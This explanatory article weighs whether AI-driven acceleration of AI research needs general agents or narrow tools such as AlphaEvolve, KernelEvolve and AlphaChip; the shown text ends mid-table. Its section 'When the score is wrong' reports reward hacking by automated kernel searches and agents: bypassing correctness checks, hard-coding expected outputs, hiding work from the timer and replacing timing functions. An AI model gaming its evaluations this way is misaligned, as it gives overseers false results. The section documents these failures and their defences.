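# Whether accelerating AI research needs general agents or only narrow research tools

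## Two accounts of how AI could speed up AI research

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) work largely on computers. They write programs, train models on data, measure how well the models perform and decide what to try next. AI systems can now do some of this work. The improvements they help find go into the next generation of systems, which may then help a little more. Since the 1960s, writers have asked how fast this feedback loop could run.

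In one account, a single machine that can do whatever a human researcher does designs its own successors or rewrites itself. In the other, many narrow tools each automate one part of research, and people or other software connect them. Both accounts allow that AI could speed up AI research enormously, but they differ over what kind of AI this takes, and so over how much of the process people would still see and direct.

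### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the first account its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. It could therefore improve on its own design, since people produced that design, though Good left this step implicit. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes the process as a chain in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than its maker at AI research as well as at other things.

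Good defines his machine as one that surpasses people at everything, but the chain of improvements in his argument depends only on its ability to design machines. A machine that designed superb AI systems but wrote bad poetry would serve just as well. Whether such a machine is possible depends on how many other abilities good design requires, which his argument doesn't settle. A chain of improvements also doesn't have to lead to an explosion. If each step brings half the gain of the step before, the total gain stays finite however long the chain runs.

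Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had sketched how the first step might go. People educate a machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. By "explosive" development he meant development far faster than any science had yet seen, and his guess for the date was 1978. In this sketch, the machine that does the designing is separate from the one it designs. Good suggested self-modification only as a remedy for a selfish machine that might not wish to design its own replacement. It could be allowed to improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also expected the machines to communicate, perhaps so closely that it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several".

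Good doubted that people would fully understand the results. In the abstract of the 1965 paper, he expected his theory of the brain to explain only part of the first machine's behaviour, and he declined to guess what principles such machines would use to design their successors.

### One system that improves itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, made self-modification central to this account. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts how he popularised the term "recursive self-improvement". He also gave the name "seed AI" to the system that would start the process. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) identified a premise that Good had passed over when he wrote "unquestionably". The philosopher David Chalmers calls this premise the proportionality thesis, which holds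 that an increase in a system's intelligence yields a proportional increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky considers the size of this return an open problem. He illustrates it with a nuclear reactor's multiplication factor, k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron gives rise to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

He describes three cases and gives each its own supporting argument.

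- If k is below 1, the process fizzles. Most search problems are so vast that an amount of thinking w buys an improvement of only log(w), and reinvesting the improvement buys log(w + log(w)). With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first value is 6.908 and the second 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- If k is slightly above 1, AI behaves like the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. No single system matters much beside billions of people, and growth speeds up gradually as machines take over a larger share of the thinking. Yudkowsky attributes this view, with some caution, to the economist Robin Hanson.
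- If k is well above 1, there is an explosion. The evidence offered is human evolution: brains improved greatly without exponentially greater evolutionary effort, and people have never been able to put their discoveries back into the brain itself, as an AI could.

The delay between rounds matters as well as k. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The rise was this slow because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's fast scenario also depends on short delays. A system gains a great deal by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing time on existing computers, before it has to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

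These are analogies with evolution, economics and physics, and none of them measures the returns to AI research, which Yudkowsky himself presents as an open problem. His earlier writing was bolder. According to a summary of his 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process applied to itself should either flatline or "FOOM", with almost no chance of progress at anything like a human pace. That expectation best fits a closed system, because when people, chips and other software contribute, the pace also depends on them. k does not require a single system either, since Yudkowsky asks the same question about a global population of AIs.

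### Many tools and no self

Eric Drexler, writing at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a feedback loop that doesn't need a self-improving machine. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) breaks AI research into many technical tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for model architectures and designing chips. Drexler's slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) likewise call research and development "a bunch of tasks to automate". The tasks are loosely coupled, and none of them requires universal competence. If AI can automate any given set of human tasks, it can automate these too, one by one and in the limit all of them. The resulting tools help to build better tools, so improvement is "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents".

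Drexler calls the end state comprehensive AI services, a pool of systems that perform tasks, including the task of developing new services. It would deliver what people want from artificial general intelligence (AGI) without an AGI agent at the core. In a talk at EA Global (2018), he described agents as one of the technology's useful products rather than its centre.

Drexler argues that nobody would build a self-improving agent instead, mainly because putting abilities inside a single agent does not make them simpler. The agent would need every ability that automated research needs, and would have to combine them in one autonomous system. Any technology able to produce such an agent would already be able to develop AI, and developers would naturally apply that ability to their existing tasks. They would also do better to pool experience from many copies of a system and upgrade them centrally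 than to let each copy alter itself.

Drexler calls automating research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, so his is not the slow or cautious account. He expects people to move from technical implementation towards describing tasks and judging performance, and he thinks basic research needs little human intervention. He concedes that in 2019 people still had to define the space in which an automated search looked for new model architectures, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. He also concedes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he thinks someone will probably build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it.

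His later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* adds cases from practice. Researchers once derived by hand the gradients used to adjust a neural network, which was slow and error-prone and had to be done for every new family of models. Software such as Theano automated the mathematics, and far more people could then build neural networks. Better methods for choosing training settings have often been about ten times as efficient as trying every combination. Drexler accepts that relieving one bottleneck brings only incremental change and that a revolution would require removing all of them. He treats coordinating the tools as one more task to automate. This is the weak point in his argument, because his examples show tools speeding up separate tasks but don't show that joining those tasks together is a task like the others.

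### The research loop

Drexler divides research by subject matter, but dividing it by stage shows more clearly where the two accounts differ. For example, a team trying to make a language model train faster repeats a cycle of seven steps.

1. Choose a question. The team could look at data loading, at communication between chips or at one slow calculation. It picks the calculation.
2. Propose a change. Someone suggests reordering the calculation so that the chip fetches numbers from memory less often.
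3. Implement it. An engineer rewrites the kernel, the small and heavily used program that runs this one operation on the chip.
4. Run it. The team trains a small model twice, once with the old kernel and once with the new.
5. Score it. A program records the time per training step and the accuracy of the finished model.
6. Interpret the result. Training is 8 percent faster but the model is slightly less accurate. The team has to decide whether that is chance, a rounding error or a real cost, and whether a large model would behave in the same way.
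7. Adopt the change. The new kernel goes into the next full training run, and the next model arrives sooner or costs less.

A narrow research optimizer takes over the middle of this loop, steps 2 to 5, and may repeat them thousands of times. It searches for a better version of one artefact, such as a kernel or a chip layout, as measured by a score that people have set. People still choose the question, interpret the results and decide whether to adopt them. A general research agent carries out most of the steps on many kinds of problem and decides for itself what to do next. In Drexler's account, every step must be covered, but different systems can cover different steps, whereas in the account that descends from Good, one system covers them all.

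### Capability, generality and autonomy

"A general AI researcher that works by itself" combines three properties. Capability is how well a system performs a given task. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it can perform. Autonomy is how many decisions it makes, and how long it works, without a person's direction. These tend to rise together over a human career, since senior researchers usually know more, handle a wider range of work and need less supervision. A machine can be high in one and low in another.

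A chess engine plays better than any human and does nothing else. It picks its own moves, but only in a game that somebody has started. A chatbot that only answers questions can explain a proof, draft a contract and translate a recipe, but it does nothing between messages. A thermostat has one task and hardly any capability, yet it controls the heating unsupervised for years.

Generality in this sense concerns what a system can already do. Drexler separates competence from the ability to learn. He argues that an ideal learning algorithm could acquire any skill, but no trained system will have acquired them all, because time, data and computing power are limited. Developers also routinely release trained systems that no longer learn.

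*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise treats capability and autonomy as separate conditions in its analysis of catastrophic risk. It adds access to outside systems as another condition, and points out that people can do severe harm with AI that has little autonomy.

### Three senses of "narrow"

The word "narrow" may describe an AI system's task, the system itself or its permissions. A chess engine is narrow in all three senses, while machine translation is narrow only in some. Drexler uses translation to show that a bounded task, with text going in and text coming out, can benefit from deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, so the system that does this narrow task best is broad.

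Today's code-search tools, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also combine narrow and general features. They have the narrow task of improving one program against one score, but the suggestions come from a general language model. The model has tight permissions and can do little more than submit candidate programs to an evaluator, the program or procedure that scores them. If developers gave the same model a command line, a computing budget and an open-ended instruction, the system would be much closer to a general research agent, without any change to the model itself.

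Such a tool's success therefore partly supports each side. It supports Drexler because a bounded task with a fixed score was enough, without an autonomous researcher. But the tool uses a general model to do its narrow job, so its progress depends partly on progress in general models. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler writes that "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool", then grants that language models now supply a more integrated generality, which helps in understanding tasks, reviewing results and using other tools. Both statements can be true if that generality is convenient but replaceable. The essay gives no evidence on how hard it would be to replace it with specialised parts.

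### Acceleration and recursion

Three kinds of speed-up also need separate names. The first, acceleration, is any rise in the rate of AI progress, whatever its cause. A company may accelerate progress without help from AI by doubling its stock of chips. Yudkowsky similarly distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general economic speed-up. An example of the latter is a model of Hanson's in which software copies of human brains make the economy double within months, although none of them is smarter than an existing person.

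Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, with each improved system contributing more to the next round. Definitions differ on how much of the work AI must do. Forethought applies the term even where humans still do almost everything, and Drexler's claim that AI already improves recursively makes sense on that reading. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wrote in 2026 that such systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared", as Der Spiegel (2026) reported. It evidently had a stricter definition in mind, so its statement does not conflict with Drexler's. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, allow for many forms of recursive improvement, including models that produce training data for their successors. They expect the largest effect if AI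 research can be fully automated.

Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee this. For example, an AI assistant might make research 10 percent faster than it would be without AI, and that research might produce an assistant that makes it 15 percent faster, followed by versions that reach 17.5 and 18.75 percent. Each version helps more than the last, but the increases halve each time, so the speedup never passes 20 percent. Acceleration sustains itself only if the gains from each improvement outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

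The other extreme is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would in theory fit into two years. Genewein and colleagues regard sustained growth of this kind as a strong assumption. Frictions usually slow such growth into an S-curve long before that point, and nobody yet knows when the slowdown would come for AI research.

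## How an automated search for better code works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is probably the best-known narrow research optimizer for code. It works by a kind of artificial evolution. A language model proposes changes to a program, a computer scores each changed version, and the high-scoring versions become the starting point for more changes.

Programmers have evolved programs in this way for decades, but they used to hand-write the rules for altering them. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper on the system, points out that such rules are hard to design and may miss what matters in a particular field. A language model can replace these rules, because its training on large amounts of code and text makes its edits more sensible than random ones.

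FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024, worked like this on a small scale. It evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, and each trial had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. It needed millions of suggestions from small language models. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines, in any programming language, and can optimize several scores at once. Its trials can run for hours on many chips, and it needs only thousands of suggestions.

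### What people supply

A user gives AlphaEvolve a working program, which can be crude, and an evaluator that scores it. AlphaEvolve can rewrite only the blocks marked in the code. The evaluator is usually a short Python function that runs a version of the program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. For example, if a mathematician wants the largest possible graph with a certain property, the evaluator runs the program to build a graph, checks that it has the property and returns its size. Users can also add background, such as equations, pieces of code or research papers.

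### One candidate's path through a round

One of Google's own uses of the search was to speed up a kernel that multiplies large matrices. Large matrices don't fit in a chip's fast memory, so the kernel splits them into tiles and processes them one at a time. Someone has to choose the tile size. Larger tiles mean fewer accesses to slow memory, but a tile that extends past the edge of the matrix wastes computation.

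Suppose the first matrix has 300 rows and the tiles are 256 rows high. The chip needs two tiles and computes 512 rows, of which 212 are empty. With tiles of 128 rows, it needs three and computes 384 rows, a quarter less work, but it now fetches the second matrix three times instead of twice. The faster choice depends on the chip, and timing both is the dependable way to find it.

The system searches for a better version of a short function that takes the shapes of the matrices and returns a tile size. The details of the following round are invented, but the steps are AlphaEvolve's.

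1. Draw from the store. A database holds earlier versions of the function with their scores. The system picks one as the parent, here a version that always uses 256-row tiles and takes 100 microseconds on average. It also picks a few others as inspiration.
2. Build the prompt. The system puts these programs and their scores into a text, along with the engineers' notes and instructions for formatting a change.
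3. Propose an edit. The language model returns the exact lines to remove and the lines to put in their place. The new lines halve the tile height whenever the last tile would be mostly empty.
4. Run the result. The system makes the swap, which produces a child program, and tries it on a few matrix shapes. A child that crashes or does badly goes no further. This one passes and runs on the full set of shapes.
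5. Score it. The average time falls to 96 microseconds, so the child gets a better score than its parent.
6. Store it and select. The child enters the database with its score, and later rounds can build on it.

A search that kept only the top-scoring program would soon get stuck on one idea, so AlphaEvolve's database uses ideas from two older techniques that preserve variety. One, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one, even if programs of other types score higher. The other splits the programs into separate populations, or islands, that evolve side by side. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs near the top of the ranking return to the database.

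Many rounds run at once. In 2025 the search used two of Google's models. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many quick suggestions, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produced a better one. The language model can also write extra instructions for its own prompts, and these evolve in a separate database.

### What AlphaEvolve found and how Google checked it

Novikov and colleagues report four improvements to Google's computing. Two concern its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs for itself.

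| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported gain | Score during the search | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule that ranks machines for incoming jobs in Google's data centres | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered | Performance in a simulator of past workloads | Recent workloads kept out of the search, then measurements in live use |
| The tile-size rule for a kernel used to train Gemini | Kernel 23% faster, training time down 1% | Running time on real TPUs | Matrix shapes kept out of the search |
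| Compiler-generated code around an attention kernel | Kernel up to 32.5% faster | Running time, with outputs compared on random inputs | Human experts confirmed that the code was correct for every input |
| An arithmetic circuit for a future TPU | Unnecessary bits removed, no figure given | Chip area and power | Formal checks on function and review by TPU designers |

The data-centre result has the strongest evidence, because the gain appeared in the simulator, on fresh workloads and then across Google's machines. The problem was stranded capacity, which occurs when, for example, a machine runs out of memory but still has spare processors. AlphaEvolve's rule is a formula of a few lines. It only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a poor formula could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to an unsuitable machine. The rule had been in use for over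 a year when Google DeepMind published its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

The kernel search had a similar safeguard. AlphaEvolve could change the tile sizes but not the multiplication itself, so no candidate could give a wrong product. The 23 percent is an average gain over a rule that experts had designed, and it cut training time by only 1 percent because the kernel is a small part of training. Days of automated trials also replaced engineering work that took several months according to the white paper, or weeks according to the announcement.

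Attention is the central calculation in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. AlphaEvolve edited attention code that a compiler had already heavily optimized and that engineers don't normally touch. The gain applies to running one configuration of one model, not training it. Google describes the savings as still to come.

The circuit change is the weakest of the four pieces of evidence for acceleration. Software used later in the chip-design process independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip might have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

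All these figures are Google's own, but outsiders can check the mathematical results more easily. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, from 1969, needed 49. The evaluator rounded every coefficient to a whole or half number, so the method is exact, and anyone can verify it by working through the algebra. On more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75 percent and beat it on about 20 percent. Mathematicians suggested most of the problems on which it made new discoveries and advised on how to set them up.

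The kernel result creates a small feedback loop because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and made Gemini cheaper to train. Novikov and colleagues say the gains are moderate so far and take months to feed into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the tool as a core part of the company's infrastructure. Engineers now use it regularly in designing the next TPUs. In two days, it found better policies for managing cache memory, a job that had previously taken people months. It also cut the data that Google's Spanner database writes for each request by 20 percent. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, describes a TPU circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the silicon, a much larger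 claim than the removal of spare bits reported in 2025. The report offers little detail on how anyone checked these results, and it has no new figure for Gemini's training time. It is better evidence that use of the tool has spread than that AI research has sped up.

### Meta's KernelEvolve

Meta built a similar system for a different reason. It runs more than a thousand models for ranking advertisements on chips from Nvidia and AMD and on its own MTIA chips, and each type of chip needs its own kernels. *KernelEvolve* (2025), which describes the system, reports that an expert takes two to eight weeks to optimize kernels for one platform and that the system does such work in hours.

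A candidate kernel's score is the reference version's running time divided by the candidate's. The reference is written in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. If the reference takes 5 milliseconds and the candidate takes 2, the candidate scores 2.5. A candidate that fails to run, or whose output differs from the reference's by more than a small tolerance, scores zero.

The team report speed-ups of 1.25 to 17 times, but these ratios depend heavily on the code used for comparison. They compared one kernel, a convolution that compresses a user's history, with two existing versions. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the new kernel ran 2.30 times as fast as PyTorch's standard routine but only 1.62 times as fast as a workaround that engineers already knew. It ran 1.06 times as fast as the same workaround on AMD's MI350 and 4.71 times as fast on Meta's own MTIA v3, where the existing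 software was less mature.

The search for this kernel took 300 steps and tuned it to the matrix shapes that Meta uses in production. On a much larger shape, picked at random, it ran at about half the speed of the workaround, so Meta switches back to the standard library whenever the new kernel is slower.

The engineers also had to supply information about Meta's own chips. Little public text exists about them, so language models tended to write code for ordinary graphics processors (GPUs), and this code failed to compile or gave wrong results. The team wrote a library of more than 100 documents on hardware and optimization, and the system adds the relevant ones to each prompt.

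### Three conditions

The method needs a score that a computer can calculate, trials that take little enough time and compute to repeat thousands of times, and something to improve that a language model can edit as text.

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic score, which rules out problems that require experiments by hand. A language model can grade qualities such as simplicity, but Google has not tuned AlphaEvolve to rely on such judgements. Even when an automatic score is possible, finding a good one can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that steered the search towards valid solutions.

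The amount of computing each trial needs limits what the search can improve. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on each candidate. Testing 2,000 candidates would then take 200,000 hours, which a large company can provide. But if the only convincing test of an idea is to train a full-size language model, nobody can run it thousands of times. The search then has to test ideas on a small model, and people must judge whether the gains will carry over to the full-size one.

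A search that edits text can work on more than software. Engineers describe circuits in a written language called Verilog, so AlphaEvolve could edit one. For a mathematical object, it can evolve a program that builds the object or searches for it. However, Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* specifies that the starting code must already work. Somebody with a vague idea for a new way of training models must first turn it into a program that runs.

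### When the score is wrong

An evolutionary search raises whatever score the evaluator returns. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score improves but what people wanted does not, and *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* identifies this as a main way these systems can fail.

The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese start-up Sakana AI presented in February 2025. It combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia's chips. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. Sakana released its best kernels, and a Twitter user who inspected them found that some were bogus, according to Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research. The search had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which in some cases made it possible to bypass the correctness check.

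*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes a flaw of this sort in KernelBench, the benchmark on which Sakana tested its system. The evaluator ran the reference program immediately before the candidate, and the candidate's output went into memory that still held the reference's correct answer. A kernel could therefore pass after computing only part of the answer, and it ran fast because it did less work. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists an extreme version, a kernel that does nothing. *Kevin* fixed the flaw by running the candidate first.

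Sakana apologised and tightened its evaluator. In the statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, it added that the search could find other novel exploits in the benchmark's tasks. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) summarises a later paper by Sakana's researchers, which documents kernels with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Some of these kernels had the expected outputs written into their code.

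Sakana's original results showed a median speed-up of 1.13 over PyTorch's ordinary mode, with 63 successful tasks. When *EvoEngineer* (2025) reran the released kernels, the median fell to 0.82, which is slower than PyTorch, and the successes fell to 22. The paper warns that the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because Sakana's scripts were not public. It also repeated the whole search with the flaw repaired and got a median of 1.10. So the method did produce faster kernels, but the typical gain was about 10 percent, far below the headline figures, which described the best cases.

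Other groups have had the same problem. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a system trained by trial and error was credited with an 18-fold speed-up because it moved work to where the timer didn't record it. The paper warns that people often have to inspect the code carefully to catch such cases. For *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of GPU kernels, researchers checked every kernel that their AI agents submitted and rejected 589, or 14.5 percent, though the checks may have missed others. The most common trick was to calculate with less precise numbers than the task required. Other kernels replaced the function that measured the time, or saved the correct answer during the accuracy check and replayed it during the speed test.

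The risk of a misleading test score depends largely on what a candidate program can change. Google's tile-size function could not affect the result of the multiplication or the clock that timed it. A system that writes whole kernels can tamper with both, so it needs stronger defences. At Meta, a fixed program separate from the language model generates the test code, and written rules forbid kernels that only call an existing library. Test inputs kept out of the search can expose hard-coded answers, but they don't help if the candidate can change the clock.

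### Who does which step

The search handles the middle of the research loop, from proposing a change to scoring it. People decide what counts as better when they write the evaluator, and they sometimes contribute to the proposals too. For some matrix sizes, Google's researchers got better results when they put their own ideas into the starting program.

Language models and people also share the work of interpreting results. In KernelEvolve, a language model reads the measurements from each trial, works out why a kernel is slow and recommends what to try next. People judge the result of the search as a whole. The chip's designers reviewed the TPU circuit, and people checked the attention kernel in a way that no random test could replace.

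To test how good the language model has to be, Novikov and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. When they replaced the mix of Gemini models with a single small one in the search for faster matrix multiplication, the results were significantly worse. This change removed variety as well as strength, so the drop may not be due to model strength alone. Results also suffered when the researchers restarted every attempt from the original program instead of building on earlier successes, so the gains came from the evolutionary search as well as from the model.

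FunSearch did not benefit from larger models. A likely reason is that the model wrote only one short function and was given little besides earlier solutions, so a stronger model had few chances to do better. AlphaEvolve gives the model more context and works on longer programs.

The model doesn't have to be Google's. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Its developers also report good results for the cost with models that anyone can download, though these are still general language models. The comparison relied on AlphaEvolve's reported scores rather than running both systems with equal computing budgets.

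The first effect of using a weaker model is probably that the search needs more trials. FunSearch needed millions of suggestions where AlphaEvolve needs thousands, although the two differ in more than their models. Extra trials hardly matter when each takes a second, but they make a problem impractical to solve when each takes 100 hours of computing. Better general models can therefore let this narrow method handle more problems, even if nothing else about the tool changes.

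## Automated chip design and its slower loop

A kernel can't run faster than its chip allows, however well engineers tune it. Raising that limit requires a new chip, and AI helps design those too. Google's AlphaChip, probably the best-known tool for this, is narrow in every sense because it does one task, has no autonomy beyond it and contains no general language model.

### Chip placement as an optimization problem

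Engineers describe a chip in code, and software turns the code into a netlist, which lists the chip's components and their connections. Most components are standard cells, tiny circuits that each perform a simple logical operation. Others are macros, much larger ready-made blocks such as memories. Placement gives every component a position on the chip. *DiversePlace* (2026), a paper on automating this step, notes that the macros' positions strongly constrain everything that follows, including the standard cells, the wiring and the timing.

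Engineers want a chip that is fast and small and uses little power. Measuring these requires laying out all the wires first, which takes far too long for a program that tries thousands of layouts. Placement tools therefore minimise a proxy cost, a rough score that is quick to calculate. AlphaChip's proxy cost has three parts.

- Wire length. The usual estimate takes the points that one wire must connect, draws the smallest rectangle around them and adds its width to its height. For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7.
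- Density, or how tightly the components crowd together.
- Congestion, or how many wires have to squeeze through the same area.

These goals conflict, because packing blocks closely shortens the wires but leaves less room for the wires. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), an independent test of AlphaChip, scores a layout by adding its wire length, half its density and half its congestion, so a lower score is better. One layout had a wire length of 0.066, a density of 0.755 and a congestion of 1.053, each on its own scale, for a score of 0.97.

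### How AlphaChip places blocks

*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2020) treats placement as a game that a neural network learns by trial and error. The network puts the macros on a grid one at a time. After the last one, a conventional program adds the standard cells and calculates the wire length and congestion. These two measurements determine the network's reward, and training makes the choices that led to good layouts more likely.

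*Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the shortcuts that make this feedback fast. The program groups standard cells into clusters, ignores exactly where a wire meets a block, and allows only a limited set of positions. According to the paper, these approximations save a lot of time and reduce the quality of the feedback only a little.

AlphaChip is also meant to improve with experience. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained a network to predict the quality of finished layouts for many netlists, then built the placement system on it. After training on enough chip blocks, the system should quickly produce good layouts for blocks it was not trained on.

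The team published the method in *Nature* in 2021. *Computers Making Computers*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports the paper's main claim, that the system produced a layout for an upcoming TPU in six hours instead of the usual weeks. In 2024, Google DeepMind named the method AlphaChip and released a pre-trained version. Its announcement, *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, described the layouts as "superhuman" and said Google had used the method in its last three generations of TPUs. A later interview with the method's creators, Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, puts the number at four. Such long use shows that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but not what Google's engineers would have achieved with other software in the same time.

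### The dispute over AlphaChip

In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues questioned Google's claims about AlphaChip in a replication they presented at ISPD, a chip-design conference. They compared AlphaChip with older methods such as simulated annealing, which moves blocks at random and keeps the changes that help. Early in the search, it also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck. Igor Markov, another chip-design researcher, argued against AlphaChip in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024.

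Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the replication had not followed their method as described in *Nature*. They said Cheng's team had skipped the pre-training, used a twentieth as many experience-gathering processes and half as many GPUs, stopped training before the results levelled off, and tested on chips unlike modern ones. They also said Markov's "meta-analysis" covered only three papers: the one in *Nature*, the replication, and an unpublished paper that he had written but did not disclose as his own. If that is right, his article adds little independent evidence.

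The complaint about pre-training is the most serious, because AlphaChip is supposed to learn from experience better than other methods do. Cheng's team has since added pre-trained versions to its assessment. The table gives the team's results for BlackParrot, an open-source processor. The pre-trained version shown appears to be the one Google released. The timing shortfall is the total delay of signals across all paths that miss their deadline, measured from that deadline.

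| Method | Proxy cost | Final wire length (commercial tool = 1) | Timing shortfall (nanoseconds) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.057 | 2.06 | 1,203 | 57 hours on 8 GPUs and 576 CPUs |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 1.43 | 1,487 | 64 hours on 8 GPUs and 576 CPUs |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 1.25 | 3,013 | 11 hours on 80 CPUs |
| Commercial tool | 1.024 | 1.00 | 356 | 20 minutes on 8 CPUs |

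Pre-training lowered AlphaChip's proxy cost and shortened the wires considerably, so Goldie and colleagues were right that it matters. Simulated annealing still reached a lower proxy cost with far less computing, but it had by far the worst timing. The commercial tool came third on proxy cost and first on both final measures. At least on this design, proxy cost was a poor guide to the finished chip, which weakens any claim that a method is better because its proxy cost is lower.

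The dispute remains open. Google's best evidence comes from TPUs, whose designs outsiders can't test. The critics' evidence comes from public designs, at least one of them for a 45-nanometre manufacturing process, while leading chips use 3 or 5. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems of this kind often fall short of expert layouts because their reward mostly measures wire length. The researchers start from finished expert layouts, infer the steps that could have led to them and train a model to reward similar steps. They report that even one expert design is enough to learn from. If this works on industrial chips, the tool would still be narrow, but its standard for a good layout would come from human experts.

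### General models as design assistants

By 2026, general language models were also helping to design chips. The most detailed case is Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI (2026) developed with the chip company Broadcom for inference (running finished models rather than training them). The models worked mainly on the code that describes the circuits. Engineers wrote parts of it in XLS, an open-source system that resembles ordinary programming and translates the code into Verilog. Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años* reports that Chris Leary of OpenAI explained that AI was much better at things that looked like software.

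In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its models reduced the area of standard cells in two main parts of the chip, by about 13 percent in the vector unit and 10 percent in the matrix unit. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15 percent less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI has since confirmed that these changes work in the manufactured chip.

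The models contributed much less to physical design, the later stage that includes placement. According to Xataka, that stage still depended heavily on Broadcom and human engineers. General models were therefore weakest in the part of the process that Google built AlphaChip for.

OpenAI then applied the same approach to chips from AMD. It reports improvements of up to 14 percent in power, performance and area on AMD's flagship GPU designs, compared with versions that engineers had already heavily optimized. It describes this as roughly a year of progress in under five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it has sent for manufacturing, and has confirmed single-digit gains on parts of its next flagship CPU. The 14 percent is the best result, so it doesn't imply that a whole GPU would be 14 percent better. The figures also come from OpenAI, which has an interest in favorable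 results.

For the AMD work, the model used software from Synopsys, a maker of chip-design tools, to check that each rewritten circuit behaved like the original and to measure what the rewrite gained or lost. In AlphaEvolve, which has also simplified a circuit for a TPU, a model likewise proposes changes and separate software evaluates them.

OpenAI also tested successive models on two small open-source processors, asking the models to change the designs so that each processor could execute more instructions per second. A design scored zero if it didn't work or took up more than 16 times the original area, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*. The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did best. The models also did better when they redesigned a processor from its specification than when they optimized the existing code. For these small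 processors, a broader task brought larger gains, although a complete redesign is harder to verify.

### How long one round of hardware takes

Jalapeño's calendar shows how long an improvement in chip design takes to reach a data centre.

| Stage | Dates | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | Late 2024 to late 2025 | Engineers, AI models and design software |
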